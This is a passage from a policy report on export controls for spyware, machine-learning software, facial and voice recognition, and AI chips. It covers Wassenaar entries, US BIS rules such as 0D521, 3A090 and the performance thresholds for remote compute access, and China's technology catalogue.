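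Governments can also withdraw a licence. The best-known case is that of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold police forces and intelligence services a system for taking over phones and computers. In July 2015 hackers published its internal files, including details of its customers. The following spring, the Italian government revoked the general permit under which the company had been exporting to dozens of countries, so it needed separate approval for each sale outside the EU. Italy could do this because the product was on the list. But the licensing system had allowed the company's exports before the leak, and the public learned about its customers from the stolen files.

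How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the government that applies it. In 2022 the Greek government admitted that it had licensed Intellexa to export the spyware Predator to Madagascar. The investment firm Novalpina Capital said that Bulgaria and Cyprus had granted export licences to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. Both countries denied it, and neither had to publish anything that would have settled the matter.

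### Spyware makers inside the system

Companies can avoid a control by moving somewhere that does not apply it. Soon after the controls were introduced, FinFisher, which made the spyware FinSpy, reportedly moved its FinSpy work to offices outside the Wassenaar countries. Bromley and Maletta's figures suggest that such moves are not the main weakness of the entries, though critics often treat them as such.

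By August 2025, nearly twelve years after members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to list intrusion software, 43 companies making spyware had been found in 18 countries. Israel had 11 of them, Italy nine and India five. Italy and India belong to the arrangement, and Israel has written its dual-use list into national law. Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members but have adopted the EU's version of the list. Only two of the 43 companies, both Chinese, were in a country that has neither joined the arrangement nor adopted its list. The true number is probably higher, because public information about Chinese and Russian companies is scarce. Countries that adopt the list may also fail to enforce it. Even so, most known spyware makers work in countries that have the entry and could refuse them an export licence.

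The bigger problem is therefore what governments decide, and the arrangement gives them little guidance. It advises members to consider human rights when they license conventional weapons, but not when they license dual-use items. In many countries, an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, and the government may have to show that the export risked contributing to abuse. That is harder to show for a surveillance system than for a rifle, because the surveillance may be several steps away from the arrest or torture that follows. Switzerland dealt with this in 2015 by ordering its officials to refuse internet and mobile surveillance exports if they have reason to believe the recipient will use them for repression.

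Some sales never reach a licensing officer. The EU does not require a licence for sending intrusion software from one member state to another, although a European Parliament inquiry in 2023 found that some member governments had used spyware against critics and opponents for "purely political purposes". Suppliers can also keep the software on their own servers and let customers log in. SIPRI has warned that this strains the controls, because governments disagree about when access to a program counts as exporting it. A company that breaks into a target's accounts itself and sells only the results may not be exporting a controlled item.

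### The case for listing

Supporters never claimed that listing would end the trade. Privacy International campaigned for export controls while trying to keep research software out of them, and in *Open-source software* it described the controls as one tool among many. It also saw the danger of poorly drawn wording early, writing in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the wording has to be broad enough to cover variants of a product but specific enough to exclude everything else.

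Bromley and Maletta make the fuller case for these controls, noting that applicants must tell the government what they are selling, to whom and for what purpose, which creates a record that would not otherwise exist. The government can refuse a licence, set conditions on how the customer uses the product, and prosecute companies that export without permission. Britain and Switzerland publish enough detail for outsiders to identify surveillance licences, and journalists elsewhere have obtained records through freedom of information laws. One European maker of network surveillance systems thought being controlled could bring it more political and economic support from its government. Several other companies stayed where they were and applied for licences.

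Without the entries for intrusion software, Italy would have had a harder time stopping Hacking Team, and nobody could have counted the 13 refusals of 2017. But BIS thought that most of the items in its 2015 proposal already came under its encryption controls, so the entry added less to governments' powers than it may seem. The American measures that observers credit with hurting spyware companies most were aimed at named firms, including NSO Group, and did not depend on how intrusion software was defined.

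### Describing an item by its function

The drafters tried to describe a capability without referring to anyone's intentions, as control lists normally do. Bratus argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015) that this approach fails for software. An entry defined by function covers every tool with that function, and attackers' and defenders' tools share nearly all their functions. The changes since 2013 mostly add conditions that the definition lacked. The 2017 notes name two legitimate purposes, and ACE depends on who the customer is and whether the system's owner has agreed.

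Still, a functional entry need not fail. The other 2013 entry, for internet surveillance systems, also describes functions, but it covers only products that perform all of them: analysing internet traffic, extracting and indexing content such as messages and attachments, searching that content by personal details such as a name or email address, and mapping the relationships between people. A network engineer's diagnostic software analyses traffic but has little need to map relationships. BIS received far fewer comments on this entry.

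A longer list of conditions is easier to avoid, though, because a manufacturer can leave one out. BIS tried to limit this by forbidding exporters to ship a partial system that they intend somebody to complete abroad. The 2019 entry for *digital forensics* tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, probably has the same weakness. At least 15 companies in the EU make such tools, but member states recorded only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022 together, and none in 2024. Bromley and Maletta suspect that many products fall just short of the entry's technical conditions, and journalists have reported sales of such products.

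Older American controls avoid part of the problem by describing what a device is mainly useful for. When BIS adopted the new entries in 2021, it kept one of these older controls in force, with priority over the new ones: the "primarily useful" test for secret interception devices in 5A980. A court or licensing officer has to judge such a phrase case by case, which gives exporters less certainty than a numerical limit would. But without such a phrase, an entry for software that separates voices would cover hearing aids as well as eavesdropping equipment.

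## Has any government put machine learning itself on a control list?

The United States and China have both put machine learning on their control lists. The United States listed one narrow kind of machine-learning software in January 2020 and let the entry expire three years later. It also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the largest AI models. China has restricted exports of recommendation and speech technology since August 2020. Most other attempts stopped at a notice or a proposal.

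### Fourteen fields

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify and control *emerging and foundational technologies* that matter to national security. That November, BIS published a notice listing 14 fields in which it might find them. One was artificial intelligence, with examples that included speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision, voice cloning and AI chips. Brain-computer interfaces and surveillance technology, such as faceprints and voiceprints, had separate headings, and together the three headings covered nearly everything a modern headset does.

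The notice imposed no controls, since BIS was only asking the public how to define the technologies. Before a field such as machine translation can become a list entry, somebody has to decide which translation software is dangerous and how an exporter would recognise it. BIS never wrote a general entry for machine learning.

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, traces this caution to the Act itself, under which officials have to weigh three things before they list a technology:

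- how far other countries have developed it,
- what a control would do to its development in the United States, and
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

AI software tends to do badly on these tests because foreign developers can often train an equivalent model themselves. Cremean concludes that many software controls would be ineffective and that agencies have therefore held back from imposing them. That fits the record, but agencies might equally have held back because a workable definition is hard to write.

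### Software that learns to find trucks

The one entry that BIS did write for machine-learning software, 0D521, took effect on 6 January 2020. It covered software specially designed to train a *deep convolutional neural network*, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. Geospatial imagery means pictures of the Earth's surface, usually from satellites or aircraft, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions that maps a surface in three dimensions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software also had to do all of the following:

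- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect *positive samples* that show the object and *negative samples* that don't,
- even out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the positive samples,
- train the network on both kinds of sample to detect the object, and
- find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

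Rotation comes up twice because convolutional networks do not automatically treat an object the same way when it is rotated. Such a network slides a small grid of weights across a picture, multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. It therefore responds to a truck in much the same way wherever the truck appears, but a truck pointing east makes a different pattern of pixels from one pointing north. This matters much more in pictures from above, where trucks can point in any direction, than in street photographs, where they are usually upright. One remedy is to rotate every sample so that all the trucks point the same way. Another is to train the network on many rotated copies of each truck.

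The entry required the samples to be normalised, so software that used rotated copies instead would probably have been outside it. So would software that read its labels from a file instead of offering a graphical interface, or that trained a transformer instead of a convolutional network. These changes would not necessarily make the product much worse. The wording reads like the specification of a particular product, and BIS's rules for this series of entries allow a description as narrow as a model number.

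The entry also covered only training software. A drone carrying the trained network could recognise trucks without coming under 0D521, because the drone does no training. An equivalent entry for radios would cover the maker's training software but not the signal classifier in the customer's radio.

Within this small area, exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for the US government's own use. BIS gave only the standard reason for the series, that an item may offer a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies control. Lawyers were at first unsure whether the rule was part of the emerging-technology effort. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no direct link, while BIS later described the control as consistent with the 2018 Act.

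0D521 belonged to a temporary series that BIS uses for items that fit no existing entry. A listing in the series lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the US government has asked an international group to adopt the control. Any further extension requires a senior official to find that it serves the national interest. The United States proposed the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The members held no formal meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the control for the last time, to 6 January 2023.

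The entry still appears in the regulations, which has misled people. Under the table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software became EAR99 on 6 January 2023 unless BIS renewed or reclassified it. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in June 2026, has the same date and no later amendment, so exporters can almost certainly treat the software as EAR99. Yet Cremean, for example, writing in 2025, appears to count the 2020 rule among existing controls.

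### Signals from the brain

In October 2021 BIS asked for comments on controlling *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that read signals from the nervous system and turn them into commands for a machine. Some are surgical implants, and others are headbands whose electrodes pick up weak, noisy signals through the skin that a machine-learning model usually has to decode. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the request was still on BIS's agenda four years later, at the proposed-rule stage. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions new entries for two kinds of biotechnology equipment but none for brain-computer interfaces.

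An entry that named only the function would cover a headband for video games as well as an implant for soldiers. The drafters could avoid this by counting electrodes, as the radio entry counts channels. An electrode count would also be more reliable after the sale than most limits, because a software update can improve the decoding model but can't add electrodes.

### Faces in a crowd

The most ambitious American attempt to list an AI function came in July 2024, when BIS proposed to control facial recognition for human rights reasons. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it meant to cover systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the draft entries are broader and mention neither crowds nor mass surveillance. The equipment entry, 3A981, adds "facial recognition systems" to a line that already contains polygraphs and fingerprint equipment. The software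 entry, 3D980, covers programs specially designed to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition", although fingerprints are not used to recognise faces.

BIS included a note that would exempt ordinary device unlocking. The control would not apply to *detection*, which checks whether a picture contains a face, or to *authentication*, which checks whether the face belongs to the expected person. It also would not apply to items that let individuals into their own devices, cars, homes or workplaces. It would still apply to *identification*, which searches a database to find out whose face it is.

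A single network can serve all of these purposes except detection, because it turns a face into a faceprint and other software decides what to compare it with. The difference is in how good the network has to be. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers with probability f. If each comparison is independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of N stored faces is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With f at one in a million, the results are:

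| Stored faces | Chance that a stranger matches somebody |
|---|---|
| 1 (the phone's owner) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Meta's licence from Rank One allows up to ten million faces. A network excellent for unlocking a phone would be useless against a database of that size, so the exemption has a sound technical basis. But the proposal set no accuracy level or database size. A network good enough to search ten million faces will also unlock a phone, and one that can barely search a hundred would still be doing identification.

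Meta's NameTag would have compared the faces in front of the wearer with a stored database, which is identification. Read literally, the draft would have required a licence to export the app or the glasses to most countries, even for an owner who wanted help with names at parties, though it probably would not have if read with BIS's explanation. However, BIS had noted that cameras could be "very small and easily concealable" and no longer saw an effective difference between systems that need the subject's cooperation and those that work in secret, so there is little reason to think it meant to exclude glasses. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review also expected trouble over borderline products, such as airport systems that scan travellers' faces.

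Exporters had already told BIS that they disliked this approach. Eleven of the 22 comments on a 2020 inquiry favored controls on users and uses over controls on listed items. They argued that the items are widespread and have many uses, that an entry broad enough to stop abuse would burden harmless products, and that new technology would soon make a narrower entry obsolete. Carmakers, for example, were developing face recognition for keyless entry.

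Human rights groups wanted a broader entry. Access Now and others' *Civil society joint comments to BIS* (2024), signed by ten organisations, described how Moscow police had detained a teacher on a metro platform after matching a scan of her face to a photograph from an anti-war protest. The groups supported the proposal and asked BIS to add "remote biometric identification", meaning software that identifies one person in a larger set by their eyes, gait, voice or appearance, in ways that enable mass surveillance. This would have made it harder for a supplier to avoid the control by switching from face to gait recognition, but it would also have raised the question of whether a headset that names the people speaking nearby is a surveillance tool. The groups pointed out that facial recognition has no clear customs code either, so trade statistics can't show where it goes.

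BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The text of 3A981 in Base's *ECCN 3A981*, an undated online copy, lists polygraphs and fingerprint equipment but not facial recognition, and Miller & Chevalier mention no facial recognition entry among BIS's changes from 2025 to mid-2026. In 2025 the Commerce Department's agenda showed that a proposed rule to add and remove crime-control items had been withdrawn, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That may be the same proposal, but the description doesn't mention facial recognition. The agenda kept a separate plan to control exports to military and intelligence users.

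### Voiceprints, already on the list

A neighbouring American entry, 3A980, has long covered "voice print identification and analysis equipment" (quoted in Base's *ECCN 3A980*), and learned models now do this work. The entry sets no threshold for accuracy or number of voices, so read literally it might cover a smart speaker that tells family members apart. It might even cover the University of Washington headset, which learns the characteristics of one person's voice to follow it but does not identify the person.

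The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* suggests a narrower reading of 3A980. It explains that the fingerprint controls in 3A981, a similar entry, are meant for systems that let police search databases of potentially millions of prints, and for equipment specifically configured to support those systems. If the same reasoning applies to voices, consumer headsets fall outside 3A980. But the maker would be relying on an analogy, because the wording of 3A980 contains no such limit.

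### China's catalogue

China took a different route, through a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised this catalogue on 28 August 2020. They added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including

- personalised recommendation based on data analysis,
- speech synthesis,
- "AI interactive interface" technology, with speech recognition, microphone arrays and voice wake-up as examples, and
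- automatic scoring of spoken language.

For restricted technology, a company needs official consent before it negotiates a transfer in earnest and a licence once it has signed the contract.

Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Much of the business's value lay in the system that chooses the next video for each user, and the new entry barred ByteDance from selling that system without Beijing's permission. Two days after the entry appeared, ByteDance said it would comply with it. The sale stalled for years, partly because American courts blocked Trump's orders. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance kept a minority stake took over the American business. ByteDance licensed the recommendation technology to the venture instead of selling it, and the venture promised to retrain it on American users'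 data. The ministries had revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025, and kept the recommendation entry both times.

The catalogue gave Beijing a say in who could own the technology, but it never stopped anyone abroad from using TikTok, because the recommendation system runs on servers and users receive only the videos it picks. Similarly, the speech entries describe almost exactly what a headset does, down to the microphones, but they apply to transfers of know-how, for example through a patent licence or technical assistance. A Chinese company can ship finished headsets with all of these functions, but it may need a licence to teach a foreign factory how to train the models inside them. It is less clear how the entries would treat a file of weights sent to a foreign manufacturer, because the file is both a component of the product and a large part of the know-how.

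### Forty-two votes

Wassenaar's common list has named neural networks since the 1990s, but only as hardware. Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers", which the list defines as devices whose hardware can change the strength and number of its own connections based on past data. The chips that run AI in phones do not fit this definition well, because they multiply numbers using weights that they read from memory as data. Entry 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them or setting a threshold. That wording could describe the AI processor in almost any recent phone, but the phone would not normally fall under the entry, because exporters classify the finished product.

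In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggested adding particularly sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU control list. The entries would include technical parameters to help exporters classify training data and models, but Brockmann did not propose figures. For facial recognition, the obvious candidate is an error rate against a database of a given size, since a tester can measure it and the table above shows how quickly the task gets harder as the database grows.

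The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block such an addition. A proposal can also fail without opposition, as happened with 0D521, if the members don't have time to discuss it before a temporary national control expires. Agreement has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because the governments most eager for new controls want them partly to keep technology from Russia, which is a member. The members still revise the list, as they did for lasers and imaging sensors in December 2025, but additions in contested fields have slowed.

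Several governments have responded by writing their own controls. Spain did so in 2023, and Britain and France followed in early 2024. The United States issued controls on quantum computers and other advanced technologies in September 2024, and the EU added its 500 series in 2025. The *UK Consolidated Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) includes a British dual-use list separate from the one Britain shares with its partners.

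Russia's membership explains why entries are added slowly to the common list, which requires consensus. It doesn't explain why so few governments have put learned functions on their national lists. Governments writing their own lists no longer needed Russia's vote and could have included facial recognition or speech separation, but they mostly listed quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Such hardware is easier to control than software because it comes from few suppliers and has measurable specifications.

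### Too narrow or too broad

| Entry | Status | Would it cover the function in a headset? | Ordinary products it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software for geospatial images (US) | Expired January 2023 | No | Hardly any |
| Brain-computer interfaces (US) | Request for comments, 2021 | Only if the headset reads nerve signals | Headbands for games |
| Facial recognition (US) | Proposed 2024, apparently not adopted | Yes, if it identifies people | Glasses that remind the wearer of names |
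| Voiceprint equipment (US) | In force | Arguably, if it recognises speakers | Smart speakers |
| Speech technology (China) | Added 2020 | It covers the know-how but not the headset | None as finished goods |
| Neural computers and chips (Wassenaar) | In force | No, in a finished product | Phone chips sold separately, read literally |

None of these would cover the signal classifier in the hypothetical handheld radio described earlier. Entry 5A001.b.5 does, but it combines a function with measurable features of the receiver and never mentions machine learning.

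The geospatial entry described a method in enough detail to leave out consumer goods, but that also made it easy to avoid. The facial recognition proposal was harder to avoid because it described a function with almost no detail, so BIS used a note to exempt consumer goods. Each further exemption would have given suppliers of surveillance systems another category to try to fit their products into.

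Anyone trying to list voice separation would face the same choice. Naming only the function would also cover hearing aids. Adding the type of network and the way it learns a speaker's voice would exclude them, but a competent team could switch to another design. A third option is a performance threshold, such as recovering intelligible speech in a noisy room from someone at least 20 metres away. In the open, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 20 metres it is about 18 decibels weaker than at 2.5 metres, the longest distance in Chen and colleagues' tests. A 20-metre threshold would therefore leave a wide margin between a headset for dinner conversation and a listening device.

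No entry in the table has a threshold of this kind, and adding one would create problems. The result depends on the microphones and the software together, so neither the headset maker nor the model supplier could be sure of it alone. A company could also stay just under the threshold by designing for 19 metres, or ship a headset that reaches 15 and update its software with a better model later.

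## Can limits on chip performance reach AI in ordinary devices?

A chip's arithmetic speed is much easier to measure than how well a program recognises voices or radio signals. Since October 2022 the United States has used that speed to control AI chips, mainly through entry 3A090 for the chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. These entries avoid some of the trouble that drafters had with facial recognition and intrusion software, because an engineer can work out a chip's score from its data sheet and a software update cannot add circuits after the sale. But the thresholds are set for data centres, and a headset's processor scores less than a tenth of the main threshold.

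### How BIS scores a chip

The 2022 version of the entries counted "operations" without defining them, and exporters complained that the industry had no agreed meaning either. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps (a × b + c) that a chip can do per second, in trillions. Neural networks mostly perform such steps. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations, so an exporter multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. If a chip can work with numbers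 of several lengths, the highest score counts.

Many data sheets also give a higher speed for *sparse* calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. TPP uses the *dense* speed, with nothing skipped. Nvidia advertises a sparse speed of 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer module for robots and drones. That speed would give a score of 2,200, but the dense speed is about half as high, so the module's TPP is about 1,100.

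| Processor | Dense operations per second | Bits | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset-class AI processor | 45 trillion | 8 | 360 | 7.5% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin module | about 138 trillion | 8 | about 1,100 | 23% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D gaming card | about 294 trillion | 16 | about 4,700 | 98% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | about 330 trillion | 16 | about 5,300 | 110% |
| Nvidia H200 data-centre chip | about 990 trillion | 16 | about 15,800 | 330% |

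The headset figure covers only the part of the chip that runs neural networks. Including the chip's graphics and main processors would raise it, but not enough to bring it near the thresholds.

Under the 2023 rule, paragraph a of 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,800 and 300 square millimetres of this silicon has a density of 6.0 and falls under paragraph a. With 600 square millimetres, its density would be 3.0 and it would not be listed at all. Paragraph b covers a band of chips in between. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get around the 4,800 threshold by buying more small, efficient data-centre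 chips.

A note to the entry excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, as long as they score below 4,800. The RTX 4090, one of the two gaming cards in the table, was over this limit when the rule came out, so Nvidia made the 4090D for Chinese customers by switching off about a tenth of the same chip's processing cores. The exclusion covers the 4090D, but its density of about 7.7 would put it under paragraph a if Nvidia sold it for data centres.

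Even the RTX 4090 was not banned outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for listed chips that are not meant for data centres and for the weaker data-centre chips in paragraph b. Exporters shipping to China under this exception need a written purchase order and must notify BIS, which has 25 days to object. Military buyers do not qualify. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later put transfers inside China that need no notification under a second exception.

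BIS has since added a paragraph to 3A090 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. Its 2026 rules still use TPP and still treat chips for data centres differently from others.

### Listed chips inside larger products

Entry 4A090 covers a computer or circuit board if even one of its chips reaches the limits in paragraph a. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contain a single listed chip. BIS refused, because a company could then avoid the control by building the chip into something else. But it limited the entry to general-purpose computers, and gave network security appliances and DNA sequencers as examples of machines outside it.

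Many computers also belong under an encryption entry. The 2022 rule covered any listed item that met the chip thresholds, whatever its own entry said. Exporters objected that their compliance systems could not handle an item with two classifications. In 2023 BIS instead added a ".z" paragraph to nine entries. A laptop sold in shops normally falls under 5A992.c, the lightly controlled entry for mass-market encryption products. With a listed chip inside, it moves to 5A992.z and needs a licence or a licence exception for China. A chip that falls outside 3A090 because it is not meant for data centres does not trigger the .z paragraphs. Apple's Vision Pro would therefore change classification only if it contained a chip that scores at least 4,800, about 13 times the score of the headset processor in the table.

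The nine entries do not include 5A001 or 5A991, the two main telecommunications entries. BIS said in 2023 that it did not intend the chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch would not come under 4A090 even if it met the thresholds. So no .z paragraph would cover a military-grade radio with a listed chip and no encryption. If its maker added encrypted speech, the chip would bring it under 5A002.z. The quality of the radio's signal classifier would not affect either result. This gap hardly matters for handheld radios, because an RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and no handheld battery could power it for long. A radio mounted in a truck or a ship could use that chip.

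### Gaming cards in data centres

The seller determines whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, but the buyer may use it differently. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines how much China could achieve with gaming cards. It cites news reports that Chinese workshops were adding memory to these cards or reshaping them to fit server racks, and that resellers were stockpiling them. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using many of these cards in data centres, but it is hard to enforce on a buyer in another country.

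IAPS simulated three scenarios up to 2035, each with a Chinese buyer trying to collect as many high-end cards as possible:

- In the baseline, the buyer imports cards legally and tries not to provoke tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays the same.
- With massive investment, the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, since BIS would probably step in, and uses it as an upper limit.
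- With improved enforcement, the buyer has less access to the market and has to smuggle some of the cards.

A well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money, but they are much worse at working together. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as the cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

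Such a stockpile would have been enough to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly. Within five years, it could have trained a model using as much computing power as IAPS expected for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. It would not have kept China level with the leading developers, and would have added at most about a fifth to the computing power IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips. These results come from simulations that depend on how many chips Chinese factories make, so they are better read as rough estimates of scale than as predictions.

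IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around. The 4090D supports this view, since Nvidia needed only a small cut in performance to get below a clear numerical limit. IAPS also suggested refusing licence exceptions for companies on US restricted lists and for any future gaming card that proved well suited to large AI workloads. It wanted chipmakers to void the warranty on cards they suspected had been used in data centres in countries of concern.

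### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that could not import listed chips could still rent time on them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limited this access from 19 November 2026. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told agencies to use that term. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

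Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers listed chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS decides each application individually. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate.

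A total processing performance of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 33,000 headset processors rated at 360 each, 2,300 RTX 4090s or 760 H200s. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is 750,000 trillion operations per second (12,000,000 ÷ 16). At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023, would take about 154 days, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at their peak.

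A warehouse with 33,000 headsets would still not need a licence under this rule. The licence requirement applies only to chips, computers and other products under 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, along with related software and technology. It does not cover the new paragraph on high-bandwidth memory.

Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid by splitting or relabelling a data centre:

- Computing counts towards the threshold across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole.
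- The duty also applies when a data centre starts supplying such customers later, and whoever has the chips by then needs the licence, even if they had no part in the original export.
- Operators that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- The de minimis rule does not help, since a listed American chip going to one of these data centres stays under control whatever its share of the server's price.

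The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption will be harder to apply than the TPP threshold because the same chip can recommend videos or train a language model, so the data centre's operator has to know what its customers are running. Customers have a reason to describe their work as recommendation, and the operator may see only encrypted data and the number of chip-hours used.

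The same rule requires licences for listed chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also repealed entry 4E091, which covered AI model weights. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

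### Why a single device does not count

The thresholds fit BIS's stated aim of keeping China and other embargoed countries from training and running advanced models that could help with weapons design, cyberattacks or military planning. Training such a model takes thousands of chips that work as one machine and constantly exchange results. Suppose engineers train a model with 3 billion parameters on many chips, and each chip has to share a 16-bit correction for every parameter after each step, or 6 gigabytes per step. Sending that much data takes 0.015 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabytes per second, but a minute over a good home wireless network at 0.1 gigabytes per second. Engineers can make the chips exchange results less often, but a million headsets in separate homes would still work very poorly as a supercomputer, even with a combined TPP 30 times the threshold.

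BIS left small devices out on purpose. It wrote in 2023 that it excluded chips not meant for data centres to keep the tighter thresholds from covering more and more ordinary chips over time.

The functions that could make a headset or a radio sensitive need very little computing. A signal classifier, for example, might use 100 million operations to label one recording. Training takes about three times as many per recording, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. Going through a million recordings 100 times would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. One RTX 4090 could do that in about a minute and a half at full speed, or 15 minutes at a tenth of that speed. The 4090D, which Nvidia designed to stay below the threshold, would take only slightly longer. Collecting and labelling the recordings would be far more work than running the training.

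Chip controls could still slow the development of small models indirectly. Engineers often improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one, and a country with fewer chips can train fewer large models of its own. This probably matters for assistants that converse and reason, but less for separating voices or classifying signals, where engineers can train directly on recordings. Anyone can also distil from the open-weight models described earlier.

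The controls can also reach a device whose model runs on a server. A Chinese company might offer a translating headset and rent the computing for it in another country. In its reasons for the November rule, BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them, so the translation service would count towards the 12,000,000 limit. Only a large service would reach that limit, which is equivalent to 760 H200s, and a company that got close could move part of the work onto the headset, where no limit applies.

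The factory is the one place where the chip rules may directly affect small processors. Chip factories and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph a of 3A090 and are meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for chip designers in countries that need a licence. A modern headset processor comes from the same kind of production line as a data-centre chip, so a Chinese designer may have to prove to a foreign factory that its chip scores 360 and not 4,800. BIS has also given factories a physical sign of a data-centre chip, which is a chip or computer with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A headset's chip does not fit that description. The extra paperwork may delay a headset, but it does not restrict what the headset can do.

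### What a lower threshold would catch

If BIS wanted the entries to cover headsets, it could lower the performance threshold and drop the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres. The table shows how far it would have to lower the threshold. The PlayStation 5 figure is based on Sony's published speed of 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The hearing-aid chip is hypothetical, with an assumed speed of 50 billion 8-bit operations per second.

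| Threshold (TPP) | Speed needed at 8 bits | Products it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 500 trillion per second | RTX 4090D (4,700) |
| 1,000 | 125 trillion per second | Jetson AGX Orin (1,100) |
| 300 | 37.5 trillion per second | Headset processor (360), PlayStation 5 (329) |
| 0.4 | 0.05 trillion per second | Hearing-aid chip (0.4), nearly all phones and laptops |

A threshold of 300 would cover the headset processor, along with games consoles and many new laptops. It would still miss devices like Aurchestra, the sound separator described earlier, which runs on a hearing-aid chip. To cover those, BIS would have to cut the limit from 4,800 to about 0.4, and it would then be licensing almost everything with a modern processor.

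A headset maker could also reduce its chip's performance to get under the limit, as Nvidia did with the 4090D. If the threshold were 300, switching off a fifth of the accelerator would bring it down to 288. The maker would probably lose little, because a small voice or signal model does not need the full 45 trillion operations per second.

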